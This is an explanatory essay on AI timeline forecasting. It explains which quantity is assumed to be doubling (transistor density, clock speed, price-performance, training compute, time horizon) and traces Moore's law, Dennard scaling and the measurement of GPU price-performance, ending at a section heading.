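# Which quantity is doubling in AI timeline arguments

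## What a timeline argument assumes when it says something is doubling

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, such as doing most of the work that people now do at a computer. Many timelines are based on a quantity that doubles at a steady rate. The forecaster takes the quantity's present value, estimates the value needed for the stated ability, and counts the doublings in between. Forecasters have long used measures of computing hardware, because chips improved at a fairly regular pace for decades. But there are several hardware measures to choose from, and more for AI software, with doubling times that range from a few months to a few years.

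Readers can't tell from a doubling time alone which quantity is doubling. Between March 2025 and June 2026, published estimates gave seven months as the doubling time of three different quantities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gave it for the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, here 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. The paper's estimate was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Most of the researchers worked at METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, gave seven months for the world's AI computing capacity, and in June it gave the same figure for the record size of a single data center.

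The rates match by coincidence. Task length is measured in minutes and hours of human work, computing capacity is measured in operations per second, and the data center record describes one site at a time. The rates may also diverge. By October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that newly sold computing power was doubling every nine months.

### Converting between growth rates

Writers on AI use three notations for the same growth. The doubling time is the time a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double. The annual factor is the number by which the quantity multiplies each year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so some authors count orders of magnitude per year. With the doubling time in years, the conversions are:

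annual factor = 2^(1 ÷ doubling time)

doubling time = log 2 ÷ log(annual factor)

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀(annual factor) ≈ 0.301 ÷ doubling time

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, it grows 5× a year for leading language models. The base-ten logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so training compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so the doubling time is 0.301 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Epoch AI also puts the total growth since 2020 at about 10,000×, or four orders of magnitude. At 0.70 a year, that should take 5.7 years, which roughly matches the time it took.

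The way a growth rate is expressed affects how large a difference looks. Doubling times of 7 months and 5.2 months sound close, but they correspond to annual growth factors of 3.3 and 5, which compound to about 390-fold and 3,100-fold growth over five years.

### The gap equation

Most arguments from doubling come down to one line:

years remaining = log(compute requirement ÷ present level) ÷ log(annual factor)

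The logarithms can be in any base, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same one. The compute requirement is the amount of compute a forecaster assumes a given level of AI needs. Nobody can observe it beforehand, and estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. The present level is a measurement, or close to one. The growth rate comes from past data and a judgment that the trend will continue.

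The choice of which quantity is doubling affects the growth rate in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that some level of AI needs a million times the training compute of today's largest run. This fixes the starting level and the requirement, which are six orders of magnitude, or about 20 doublings, apart. The forecaster still has to estimate how training compute will grow from one to the other.

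| What the forecaster assumes is growing | Annual factor | Doubling time | Years to close a millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip computing power, at the traditional two-year doubling | 1.41× | 2 years | 40 |
| Computing speed per dollar, at its recent rate for AI chips | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 35 |
| Training compute | 5× | 5.2 months | 8.6 |
| Training compute and algorithms together | 15× | 3.1 months | 5.1 |

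Someone who uses either of the slow rates assumes, perhaps without noticing, that developers will spend the same amount on each training run and wait for chips to improve. The 5× rate assumes that developers will also keep buying more chips and training for longer, as they have since 2020. The fastest rate adds better methods, which let a model reach the same performance with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts that improvement at about 3× a year, and 3 × 5 makes 15. Any improvement from 2× to 6× a year is also consistent with the studies, according to the report, so the combined rate could be anywhere from 10× to 30×, and the 5.1 years could be anywhere from 6 to 4. Multiplying the two factors is valid only under conditions that need a separate argument.

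How much an error in the requirement changes the forecast depends on the growth rate. If the forecaster has set the requirement ten times too low, correcting it adds 6.6 years at a two-year doubling and about ten months at 15× a year. At 15× a year, a millionfold gap closes in 5.1 years, while at a two-year doubling only about a sixfold gap closes in that time. Two people could therefore disagree about the requirement by five orders of magnitude and still arrive at the same year, if they also disagree about what is growing.

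The equation holds only while the growth rate stays constant. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year for four years, then budgets stop rising and only chips improve, at 49% a year. The first four years cover 2.8 of the six orders of magnitude. The other 3.2 take another 18.5 years, for a total of 22.5 years instead of the 8.6 it would take at 5× throughout. Such a slowdown is plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that the leading developers cannot keep up their present growth in compute for many more years unless AI transforms the economy.

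### Work and speed

FLOP measures an amount of work in arithmetic operations, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The abbreviations are similar, and people often confuse them.

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's language model Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, has a peak speed of about 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s on low-precision (8-bit) numbers. One H100 at peak speed would need nearly 8,000 years to do that much computation. A hundred thousand of them would need 29 days. At a third of peak speed, which is closer to what real training runs achieve, they would need about three months.

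Training compute is computing speed multiplied by the length of the run, so it can grow faster than computing speed does. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the doubling time of the leading AI supercomputers' performance at nine months, or 2.5× a year, which is half the annual growth factor for training compute. Longer training runs can make up part of the difference. A forecaster who combines a requirement in FLOP with a growth rate in FLOP/s implicitly assumes that runs will stay the same length.

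### Compute to train and compute to run

Training happens once per model, and the compute it requires is a total, measured in FLOP. Running the model, or inference, uses compute every time someone uses it, so the natural measure is the speed one working copy needs, in FLOP/s. A timeline argument can use either requirement, but the two numbers are not interchangeable. Forecasters who ask what computer could match a human brain in operation have a requirement for inference, while those who ask how much computation it takes to produce such a system have one for training.

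AI companies use the same chips to train models, serve customers and run the experiments that precede a large training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, a total that covers research, training and inference. A company's compute can quadruple without its largest training run growing if the new chips are used to serve customers.

The capacity to run AI models can also grow faster than the raw speed of the hardware. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the capacity to run agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6×, while the chips' 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Peak FLOP/s is evidently a poor guide to how much useful work a chip does when it runs a model.

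### Installed stock and yearly additions

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's "total available computing capacity" was growing 3.3× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. Total capacity is a stock, meaning everything in existence at a given moment, but the trend line was fitted to quarterly chip sales, which are a flow. Epoch AI's newer estimate, published in October, was 2.5× a year since 2024, and its title referred to "new" capacity.

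A stock and the yearly additions to it grow at the same rate only after the additions have grown at a constant rate for some time. Epoch AI estimates that additions of AI compute grew roughly 6× in 2023 and about 2.5× a year afterwards. At those rates, additions that start at 1 unit rise to 6, 15 and 37.5 units over the next three years. If nothing existed before and nothing wears out, the stock goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5 units. Growth in additions drops immediately from 6× to 2.5×, while the stock grows 7×, then 3.1×, then 2.7×, and only gradually approaches 2.5×. The actual stock also grew faster than additions in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. Even if sales stopped growing, the stock would keep rising for years, though by a smaller percentage each year.

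Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Buyers had acquired the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of these were in operation by then, and if it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. The stock of chips is usually the relevant number for a timeline, since a training run can use old chips as well as new ones, but a slowdown shows up earlier in the flow of new chips.

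### The largest example and the average

The seven-month doubling time for data centers tracks the largest one at any given time. Epoch AI fitted it to ten record-setting observations since August 2024. Because the sizes and opening dates are estimates, the researchers varied both at random in 1,000 simulations, which gave growth rates from 2.3× to 5.1× a year, with a central estimate of 3.3×. The data covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. That is not a serious problem for tracking records if the largest sites are included, but it makes the data a poor guide to total capacity.

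Even for a single site, the growth rate depends on what one counts. The record for electrical power doubles every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. The record for computing capacity rises faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Training compute figures likewise describe only the largest models, which for Epoch AI means the five largest language models at any time. Epoch AI's figure for chips per dollar, however, is an average over all spending on AI chips. Comparing the two therefore means comparing the developers of the largest models with the average chip purchase.

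The largest part of a total can grow faster than the total for a while, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together hold a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Within five years they would hold about 80% of it. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's.

### Inputs and results

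Unlike transistors, dollars and FLOP, which are inputs to AI, the time horizon is a result. A forecaster can also use it in the gap equation, with hours in place of FLOP. Kwa and colleagues found a time horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. A working month is 167 hours, about 91 times as long, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, the time horizon would reach a working month in 3.7 years, at the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues, allowing for uncertainty in the trend, gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031.

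That calculation is attractive because it doesn't need a compute requirement. But the trend covers only software tasks of the kind METR tested, and it contains no information about what drove the improvement, so no one could use the time horizon data to foresee a slowdown in compute growth. Measurement may also become a problem. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

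Input trends are easier to measure and explain, but an argument based on them relies entirely on the compute requirement to connect computation to ability. The best evidence for such a connection comes from scaling laws, which describe the regular improvement in a model's technical scores as its training compute grows. Bengio and colleagues note that this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They also stress that the pattern is empirical and could break down at larger scales, and that it predicts technical scores, which are not the same as usefulness.

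Some results rise in a straight line instead of doubling. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, which summarizes how models do on many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It has no constant doubling time, and anyone who looks for one has misunderstood its scale.

Timeline arguments draw mainly on the following quantities.

| Quantity | Unit | What it leaves out |
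|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Transistors per unit area of a chip | How fast the transistors switch, and what the chip costs |
| Clock speed | Processor cycles per second | How many operations the chip performs in each cycle |
| Price-performance | FLOP/s per dollar, adjusted for inflation | How many dollars anyone spends |
| New computing capacity (flow) | FLOP/s of chips sold per quarter or year | Chips already in use, and delays in installation |
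| Installed computing capacity (stock) | FLOP/s, often as a number of H100-equivalents | Who uses the chips, and whether for training or running |
| Record data center | Peak FLOP/s at one site | Capacity elsewhere, and how long a training run lasts |
| Training compute | FLOP | The quality of methods and data, and the compute for running the model |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Ratio of the training compute an older method needs to what a newer one needs for equal performance | How much compute is available |
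| Effective compute | FLOP, restated in terms of a reference year's methods | Compute for running, and whether a gain at one scale holds at another |
| Time horizon | Skilled human time, at a stated success rate | The cause of the improvement, and work unlike the test tasks |
| Price of a fixed result | Dollars | What the most capable systems can do |
| Capability index | Points | How much practical difference a point makes |

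## Transistor density and clock speed: two trends that separated around 2005

People who say that computers double in power every two years are usually thinking of Moore's law, but Gordon Moore's forecast was about the number of components on a chip. For about three decades the difference hardly mattered, because the changes that put more transistors on a chip also made each one switch faster. In the early 2000s, clock speed almost stopped rising, while transistor density kept increasing.

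### What Moore predicted

Putting more components on one chip spreads the fixed costs over more of them, so the cost of each one falls at first. But larger circuits are more likely to contain a defect, and beyond some size the cost of discarded chips exceeds the savings. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components per chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore put that number at 50, observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and expected the rate to hold for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

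Moore based his forecast on little evidence. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew the line through five points from 1959 to 1964. The forecast did not require smaller transistors. Moore calculated that 65,000 components would fit in a quarter of a square inch at dimensions manufacturers could already achieve. The difficulty was making such large, dense circuits with few enough defects to be cheap.

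Ten years later the forecast had proved largely accurate, and Moore broke the growth down by source. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributes a factor of about 20 since 1959 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines. Another factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "cleverness", chiefly packing components into space wasted in earlier designs. The three factors multiply to 64,000, or about 16 doublings in 16 years.

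Moore thought cleverness was almost exhausted and could raise the count by at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would double the count about every 1.7 years, which he rounded to two, and he expected this new rate to apply by the end of the decade. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he recalled that the slowdown came at once because a type of memory chip expected to sustain the old rate for a few more years failed commercially.

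### Where "18 months" came from

Many writers give the doubling time in Moore's law as 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore told an interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997). In a speech to chip engineers (*Keynote Transcript*, Moore, 2003), he credited the number to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House had converted growth in components into growth in processor performance, which he decided was a little faster. Fortune's obituary of Moore (2023) similarly describes House's figure as the combined effect of more and better transistors. In an interview with Engineer Live, Moore said only that the 18 months "probably" came from House.

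The 18-month figure referred to performance, and it was slightly too fast even for that. According to data Moore presented in 2003, Intel's processors had improved by about 50% a year since 1971, which is a doubling about every 20 months. Over twenty years, doubling every 18 months gives about 10,000-fold growth, while doubling every two years gives about 1,000-fold.

### How shrinking made transistors faster

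A transistor in a processor is a switch. Voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow between two others. The reason that smaller switches were also faster appears in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974), a paper by engineers at IBM. Their recipe, now known as Dennard scaling, is to divide every dimension of the transistor by a factor k, including the thickness of its insulating layer, and to divide the voltages by k as well. The concentration of impurities in the silicon rises by k. The consequences follow in order:

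1. The electric field stays the same, because voltage and distance have shrunk equally. Charge therefore moves through the transistor at the same speed as before.
2. The current falls by k.
3. The capacitance, which is the charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt, is proportional to area divided by thickness. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
4. The time to switch is capacitance times voltage divided by current. Two factors of k on top and one below leave a switching time k times shorter.
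5. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses k² times less.
6. Each transistor also takes up k² times less area, so the power per unit area does not change.

Dennard and colleagues tested the scaling rules by making transistors in two sizes, with a scaling factor of k = 5. The smaller ones had channels one micrometer long instead of five. After the team rescaled voltage and current by five, the measured curves for the two sizes nearly coincided.

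*The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) reports that k was in practice about 1.4 for each new generation of manufacturing technology. Each generation thus doubled the number of transistors in a given area and let them run 1.4 times faster, with no more heat to remove and at about the same cost per chip. Because density and clock speed grew together, buyers had little reason to ask which one was Moore's law.

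### What happens when the voltage stops falling

The power that a circuit uses for switching is

P = CV²f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. The voltage counts twice, so Dennard scaling depended on lowering it. The table applies the formula to one generation with k = 1.4, for transistors that switch equally often per cycle.

| Change over one generation | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock both fixed |
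|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, C | 0.71× | 0.71× | 0.71× |
| Voltage squared, V² | 0.51× | 1× | 1× |
| Frequency, f | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Power per transistor | 0.51× | 1× | 0.71× |
| Transistors per area | 1.96× | 1.96× | 1.96× |
| Power per area | 1× | 1.96× | 1.4× |

With the voltage fixed and the clock speed still rising, the heat from each square millimeter nearly doubles every generation and is about 15 times as high after four. Holding the clock speed steady slows the increase to 40% a generation.

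The supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when its gate reaches a threshold voltage. Some current still flows below the threshold, and it falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. Dennard and colleagues had already identified this as the part of the transistor's behavior that does not scale. According to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005), cutting leakage a hundredfold requires raising the threshold by about 160 millivolts. At that rate, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts would multiply leakage about 300 times. Designers also could not keep the threshold fixed and lower only the supply voltage, because a transistor switches slowly when its supply is only just above its threshold.

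Horowitz and colleagues show that from the mid-1990s, supply voltage fell in proportion to the size of a chip's features, staying at roughly 10 volts per micrometer. That ratio gave 1.3 volts for the 130-nanometer generation, at which point the decline slowed or stopped. In 2003, Moore had guessed that voltage would stop falling at around one volt, but noted that several earlier guesses about limits had been wrong.

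Processor design contributed to the trouble along with leakage. Clock frequency had been doubling each generation, while transistors were getting only about 1.4 times faster. Engineers got the rest of the increase by dividing the work into ever shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each cycle. Horowitz and colleagues blame this practice and similar optimizations for most of a 30-fold rise in power per area, which happened while voltages were still falling. Counted in doublings, only about half of the growth in clock speed had come from better transistors. The other half would have ended anyway, since a step can only be so short.

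### The clock-speed plateau

In October 2004, Intel cancelled a version of its Pentium 4 processor that would have run at 4 gigahertz (GHz), or four billion cycles per second. Desktop processors today reach about 6 GHz in short bursts. If clock speeds had kept growing at their earlier rate of nearly 40% a year, they would have risen from 3 GHz in 2003 to about 7,000 GHz in 2026.

*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019), the opening chapter of a standard textbook on computer design, contains the best-known record of the change. It compares processors by their speed on a set of ordinary programs that do mostly whole-number arithmetic.

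| Period | Growth in processor performance, per year | Doubling time | Growth in clock speed, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | under 15% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | almost 40% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | under 2% |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | about 8 years | under 2% |
| After 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | under 2% |

Hennessy and Patterson round the doubling time for 1986–2003 to two years, but growth of 52% a year gives 20 months, the same as Moore's figure for Intel. The later rates probably overstate improvement in the single processor, because since 2007 the best scores have come from software that automatically spreads the work over several processors on the chip. The last row covers only the first few years after 2015, so it is weak evidence about the 2020s.

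Performance kept growing for some years after clock speed stalled, because designers could still get more work out of each cycle. But clock speed had been the largest single source of progress. *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy, 2019) breaks down a roughly millionfold improvement over 40 years. Wider data paths contributed about 4×, executing several instructions at once 10× to 20×, and multiple processors per chip about 32×. Clock speed rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz, a gain of more than 1,300×. It therefore accounted for about half of the orders of magnitude, and it has hardly grown since.

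Estimates of when the break occurred range from 2003 to 2007, depending on whether they are based on performance, clock speed or power. The exact date matters less to a forecaster than the period used to fit a trend, because a rate fitted to 1986–2003 reflects 17 years of unusually fast growth.

### Energy per computation

Growth in energy efficiency slowed too, though less sharply. In a 2011 study, Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues examined how many computations a computer performs per kilowatt-hour at full capacity. The number had doubled every 1.57 years since the 1940s, a trend now known as Koomey's law. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years, which means efficiency grows about 14-fold in a decade instead of about 80-fold.

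Dennard scaling predicts such a slowdown. The energy for one switching event is proportional to CV², so under full Dennard scaling it falls by a factor of k³, or about 2.7, per generation. With a new generation every two to three years, efficiency would double every 1.4 to 2.1 years. If the voltage is fixed, only the capacitance shrinks, and the doubling time becomes four to six years. The measured doubling time of 2.6 years is shorter than that, so designers evidently found savings elsewhere, such as stopping the clock in circuits that were doing nothing useful and adding specialized hardware, both of which Horowitz and colleagues had recommended. Scaling cannot explain all of Koomey's law, because the earliest machines in the record used vacuum tubes.

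The energy efficiency of AI hardware appears to have doubled somewhat faster than every 2.6 years recently. Epoch AI's growth rates for record data centers, 3.3× a year in computing capacity and 2.3× in power, imply that computation per watt doubles roughly every 1.9 years, although the uncertainty in the capacity figure alone could change that estimate substantially. The comparison is also inexact because Koomey's series covers general-purpose computers, while part of the gain in AI chips comes from doing arithmetic on shorter, less precise numbers.

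### What the extra transistors did

After 2005, manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they could not use them to make a single processor much faster. Instead, they put several processors, called cores, on each chip.

Splitting work between slower circuits saves power because a slower circuit can run on a lower voltage. Suppose that a circuit can run at half speed on 70% of its usual voltage. Two copies then do the work of one at full speed, and their combined power is 2 × C × (0.7V)² × (f ÷ 2), or 0.49 CV²f. The same work takes about half the power but twice the transistors, and the industry's supply of transistors was still growing. Distributing the work and collecting the results adds some overhead, but Horowitz and colleagues judged it to be modest for tasks that divide well.

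Many tasks do not divide well. If a fraction s of a program has to run in sequence, then N cores speed it up by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

This formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If 1% of a program must run in sequence, 64 cores run it 39 times as fast as one core. If 10% must run in sequence, the speedup is less than 9 times, and no number of cores can raise it above 10. A program in which each step needs the result of the previous step gains nothing from extra cores.

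Neural networks are close to the opposite extreme. Most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices produces about 17 million numbers. Each is a sum of 4,096 products, and no sum depends on any other, so a chip can calculate as many at once as it has circuits for. Nvidia's H100 runs at less than 2 GHz, about half the clock speed of the fastest Pentium 4. It reaches its peak of 2×10¹⁵ operations per second by performing about a million operations per cycle.

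For this reason, the slow growth in the last rows of Hennessy and Patterson's figures is weak evidence about the hardware available for AI. The rate of 3.5% a year applies to programs that run mostly in sequence, not to computing as a whole. Parallel hardware also has limits, because the steps of a training run have to follow one another and a language model usually produces its answer one piece of text at a time.

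Heat also remains a constraint, because power per area keeps rising even at a constant clock speed. The National Research Council put the physical limit for cooling a processor with air at about 130 watts. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, so server makers cool it with liquid or with coolers far larger than a desktop computer could hold. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's rules, continually adding transistors would eventually melt the chip. That is right in the long run, but chipmakers have kept adding transistors for about two decades since the rules failed. They have done it by keeping the clock slow, leaving parts of the chip idle and paying for more cooling.

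### Density now

The names of manufacturing processes are a poor guide to density. Chipmakers once named a process after the size of a feature on the chip, and each generation reduced that size to about 0.7 of the previous one, which doubles the density. They kept reducing the number in the name by the same proportion after it stopped matching any real dimension. In a "3 nm" process, neighboring transistor gates are about 48 nanometers apart and the closest wires about 23. If the names were measurements, moving from 3 nm to 2 nm would multiply density by 2.25. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 2 nm process, N2, at the end of 2025. For a typical mix of circuits, it puts N2's density at about 1.15 times that of N3E, its main 3 nm process.

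The two processes are about two years apart, so if every step were that small, density would take about ten years to double. Progress is slow partly because the memory cells on a processor have nearly stopped shrinking. TSMC's smallest cell took up 0.021 square micrometers in both its 5 nm process and N3E. Logic circuits have shrunk more.

AI chips made so far show faster growth, because they reflect several earlier and larger steps. Nvidia publishes the number of transistors in its main data center chips:

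| Chip | Year | Transistors in the package | Pieces of silicon | Transistors per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 54 billion | 1 | 54 billion |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 1 | 80 billion |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 billion | 2 | 104 billion |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | 2 | 168 billion |

From May 2020 to January 2026, the number of transistors per package doubled about every 2.2 years, close to the rate Moore predicted in 1975. But part of that growth came from putting two pieces of silicon in one package. The number of transistors per piece doubled about every 3.5 years. That number is a fair measure of density because all the pieces are about as large as lithography machines can print.

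Cost per transistor has improved less than density. It used to fall steadily because the price of processed silicon per unit area hardly changed, so each doubling of density halved the cost of a transistor. Moore said that price had stayed at around a billion dollars an acre throughout his career. He estimated in 2003 that the average price of a transistor had fallen from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar in 35 years, which means it had halved about every year and a half.

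Silicon from the newest processes now costs more with each generation. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, concluded in 2023 that cost per transistor had stopped falling after the 28 nm generation, which dates from about 2012. If N2, the latest process, fits 15% more transistors on a wafer, each one becomes cheaper only if the wafer's price rises by less than 15%. TSMC does not publish its prices, and press reports in 2025 put the increase anywhere from 10% to more than 50%. A 10% increase would make each transistor 4% cheaper, while a 50% increase would make it 30% more expensive.

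### Whether Moore's law has ended

Moore remarked in 2006 that people had come to use "Moore's law" for almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Much of the dispute over whether the law has ended comes from this broad use of the term. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared it dead in 2022, while Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, insisted it was alive.

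The case that Moore's law has ended is strong if the law means a doubling of transistors per chip every two years. Fortune (2024) states that the law is, strictly, no longer valid, because transistors are approaching the size of atoms and their number no longer doubles on schedule. By 2018, Intel's processors had about a fifteenth of the transistors that doubling every two years would have produced, a shortfall of almost four doublings. If the slippage began around 2000, the doubling time from then to 2018 was about 3.5 years, the same as for Nvidia's silicon in the 2020s.

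The number of transistors per package still doubles nearly on time, and defenders of Moore's law have some support from Moore for counting this way. Larger chips were one of the three sources of growth in his 1975 analysis, so the law was never about density alone. He also suggested in 1965 that it might prove cheaper to build large systems out of smaller parts, packaged separately and connected. But the defenders' case is weak by the standard of the 1965 article, which was the number of components at minimum cost per component. Larger chips counted then because they made each component cheaper. A second piece of silicon costs about as much as the first, so two pieces in a package provide twice the transistors for roughly twice the money. The case is weaker still if Shah is right about costs.

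Another reason not to extend the old line is that it was partly a plan. In 1997 Moore called the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew what they had to achieve to remain competitive and spent accordingly. The industry wrote the pace into a shared roadmap, and firms trying to get ahead of it shortened the time between generations from three years to two. The group that wrote the roadmap has since disbanded. Hennessy and Patterson counted 19 companies able to make the most advanced logic chips when the group's first report came out in 2001, and four by the time of their book. One of the four, GlobalFoundries, had by then stopped competing, which left Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

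A forecaster who cites Moore's law could mean a doubling time of 18 months for processor performance before 2003, 2.2 years for transistors per AI package, or 3.5 years for transistor density. A millionfold gap would take 30, 44 or 70 years to close at these rates. Even the density rate is not a forecast of AI hardware, because designers have also found ways to get more arithmetic from each transistor, and computing speed per dollar depends on the price of the whole chip.

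## Computation per dollar: how price-performance is measured and how fast it grows

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. It is more useful than transistor density for forecasting AI, because developers plan training runs around a budget. It is also harder to measure, because a chip's speed depends on the kind of arithmetic it does, and its price depends on who buys it and when. Published doubling times range from just over one year to more than four.

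### Choosing a speed and a price

Most recent estimates cover graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games and now do most of the computation for AI. Manufacturers give a separate peak speed for each number format a GPU supports. The traditional format uses 32 binary digits, or bits, per number. Neural networks also work well with shorter, less precise numbers, which chips process faster, especially in tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that tensor cores working on 16-bit numbers were on average about 8 times as fast as the same chip's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. On the H100 GPU, they were 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and 30 times as fast with 8-bit numbers.

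The number format can change which chip is the best buy. In 2023, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most 32-bit computation per dollar. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as much as the Radeon. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses 32-bit speeds throughout, which treats old and new GPUs alike but can understate how fast the new ones train AI. Epoch AI now multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that runs twice as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers gets the same score for both.

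All of these are peak speeds, which manufacturers calculate from the design. Real training runs reach between 20% and 70% of the peak. If that share stayed constant, it would not affect the growth rate, and AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) assumed that it was constant. But a chip can only do arithmetic on data that has arrived from memory, and Epoch AI found that the speed at which memory delivers data had doubled only about every four years, while computing speed had doubled every 2.3 years. At those rates, computing becomes about 20 times as fast in a decade, while memory becomes between five and six times as fast. Epoch AI's newer Inference Performance Index, listed on its *AI chips* page, therefore also counts memory and communication between chips.

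The price can be what a buyer pays for a chip or what a customer pays to rent one. AI Impacts estimated that in 2015, cloud computing cost around a hundred times as much as other ways of getting the same computation, so rental prices at the time reflected the cloud business more than the price of hardware. But some AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, could only be rented, so Epoch AI's 2023 study used Google's rental rates and assumed that 40% was profit.

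Purchase prices leave out electricity, and often the rest of the server. Including electricity would probably make little difference to the growth rate, because Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat.

Adjusting for inflation raises the growth rate, from 45% to 49% a year in Epoch AI's latest estimate. A dollar bought more in 2023 than in 2025, so the price of a 2023 chip is higher in 2025 dollars, and the measured improvement since then is larger.

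### The long record and the slowdown of 2017

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several attempts to measure price-performance over many decades. In 2001, the economist William Nordhaus found that it had grown by 55% a year since 1940, doubling every 1.6 years. Growth had been below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year since 1980. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 study of brain emulation, got a doubling time of 1.7 years when they counted instructions per second and 2.3 years when they counted floating-point operations. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber's 2014 series agrees with Nordhaus on about 1.6 years, but both series rely heavily on data collected by the roboticist Hans Moravec, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

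In 2017 AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence about the future of AI, checked whether the trend still held. Grace (2017) called the result a "cursed investigation". Older studies could tolerate prices or speeds that were wrong by a factor of a thousand because their trends covered ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, but an error of that size would hide any trend over six or seven years. The group found that a benchmark's results could change after an update, that sources quoted speeds without explaining how they were measured, and that many machines had no clear release price. AI Impacts also warned of a bias in its own method. The researchers looked for mistakes when a result seemed unbelievable, so any they missed probably made the results more believable.

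The researchers had two usable datasets. In the first, the peak 32-bit speed that a dollar bought had grown tenfold in 10 to 16 years. The second came from Passmark, a company that publishes benchmark scores and prices. The researchers recovered old versions of its list of the most cost-effective GPUs from an internet archive and tracked a GPU near the top of the list, skipping the very best ones because they were likely errors. Price-performance on this measure doubled every 3.7 years, compared with about every 1.2 years in the previous quarter century.

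Grace thought the slowdown was probably real. But growth was steady from 2011 to 2017 in both datasets, and the slowdown appears only in comparison with older series, which mostly covered other kinds of processors and used other benchmarks. Grace also found that the recent prices did not line up with the end of the old trend, which suggests an error in converting between measures.

A follow-up, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*, measured each number format separately. Epoch AI converts its results to price-performance doubling times of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and 1.8 years for a combined 16-bit multiplication and addition. The last figure came from only nine data points, but much of the apparent slowdown may have come from measuring GPUs in a format that designers were no longer focusing on.

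### 470 GPUs

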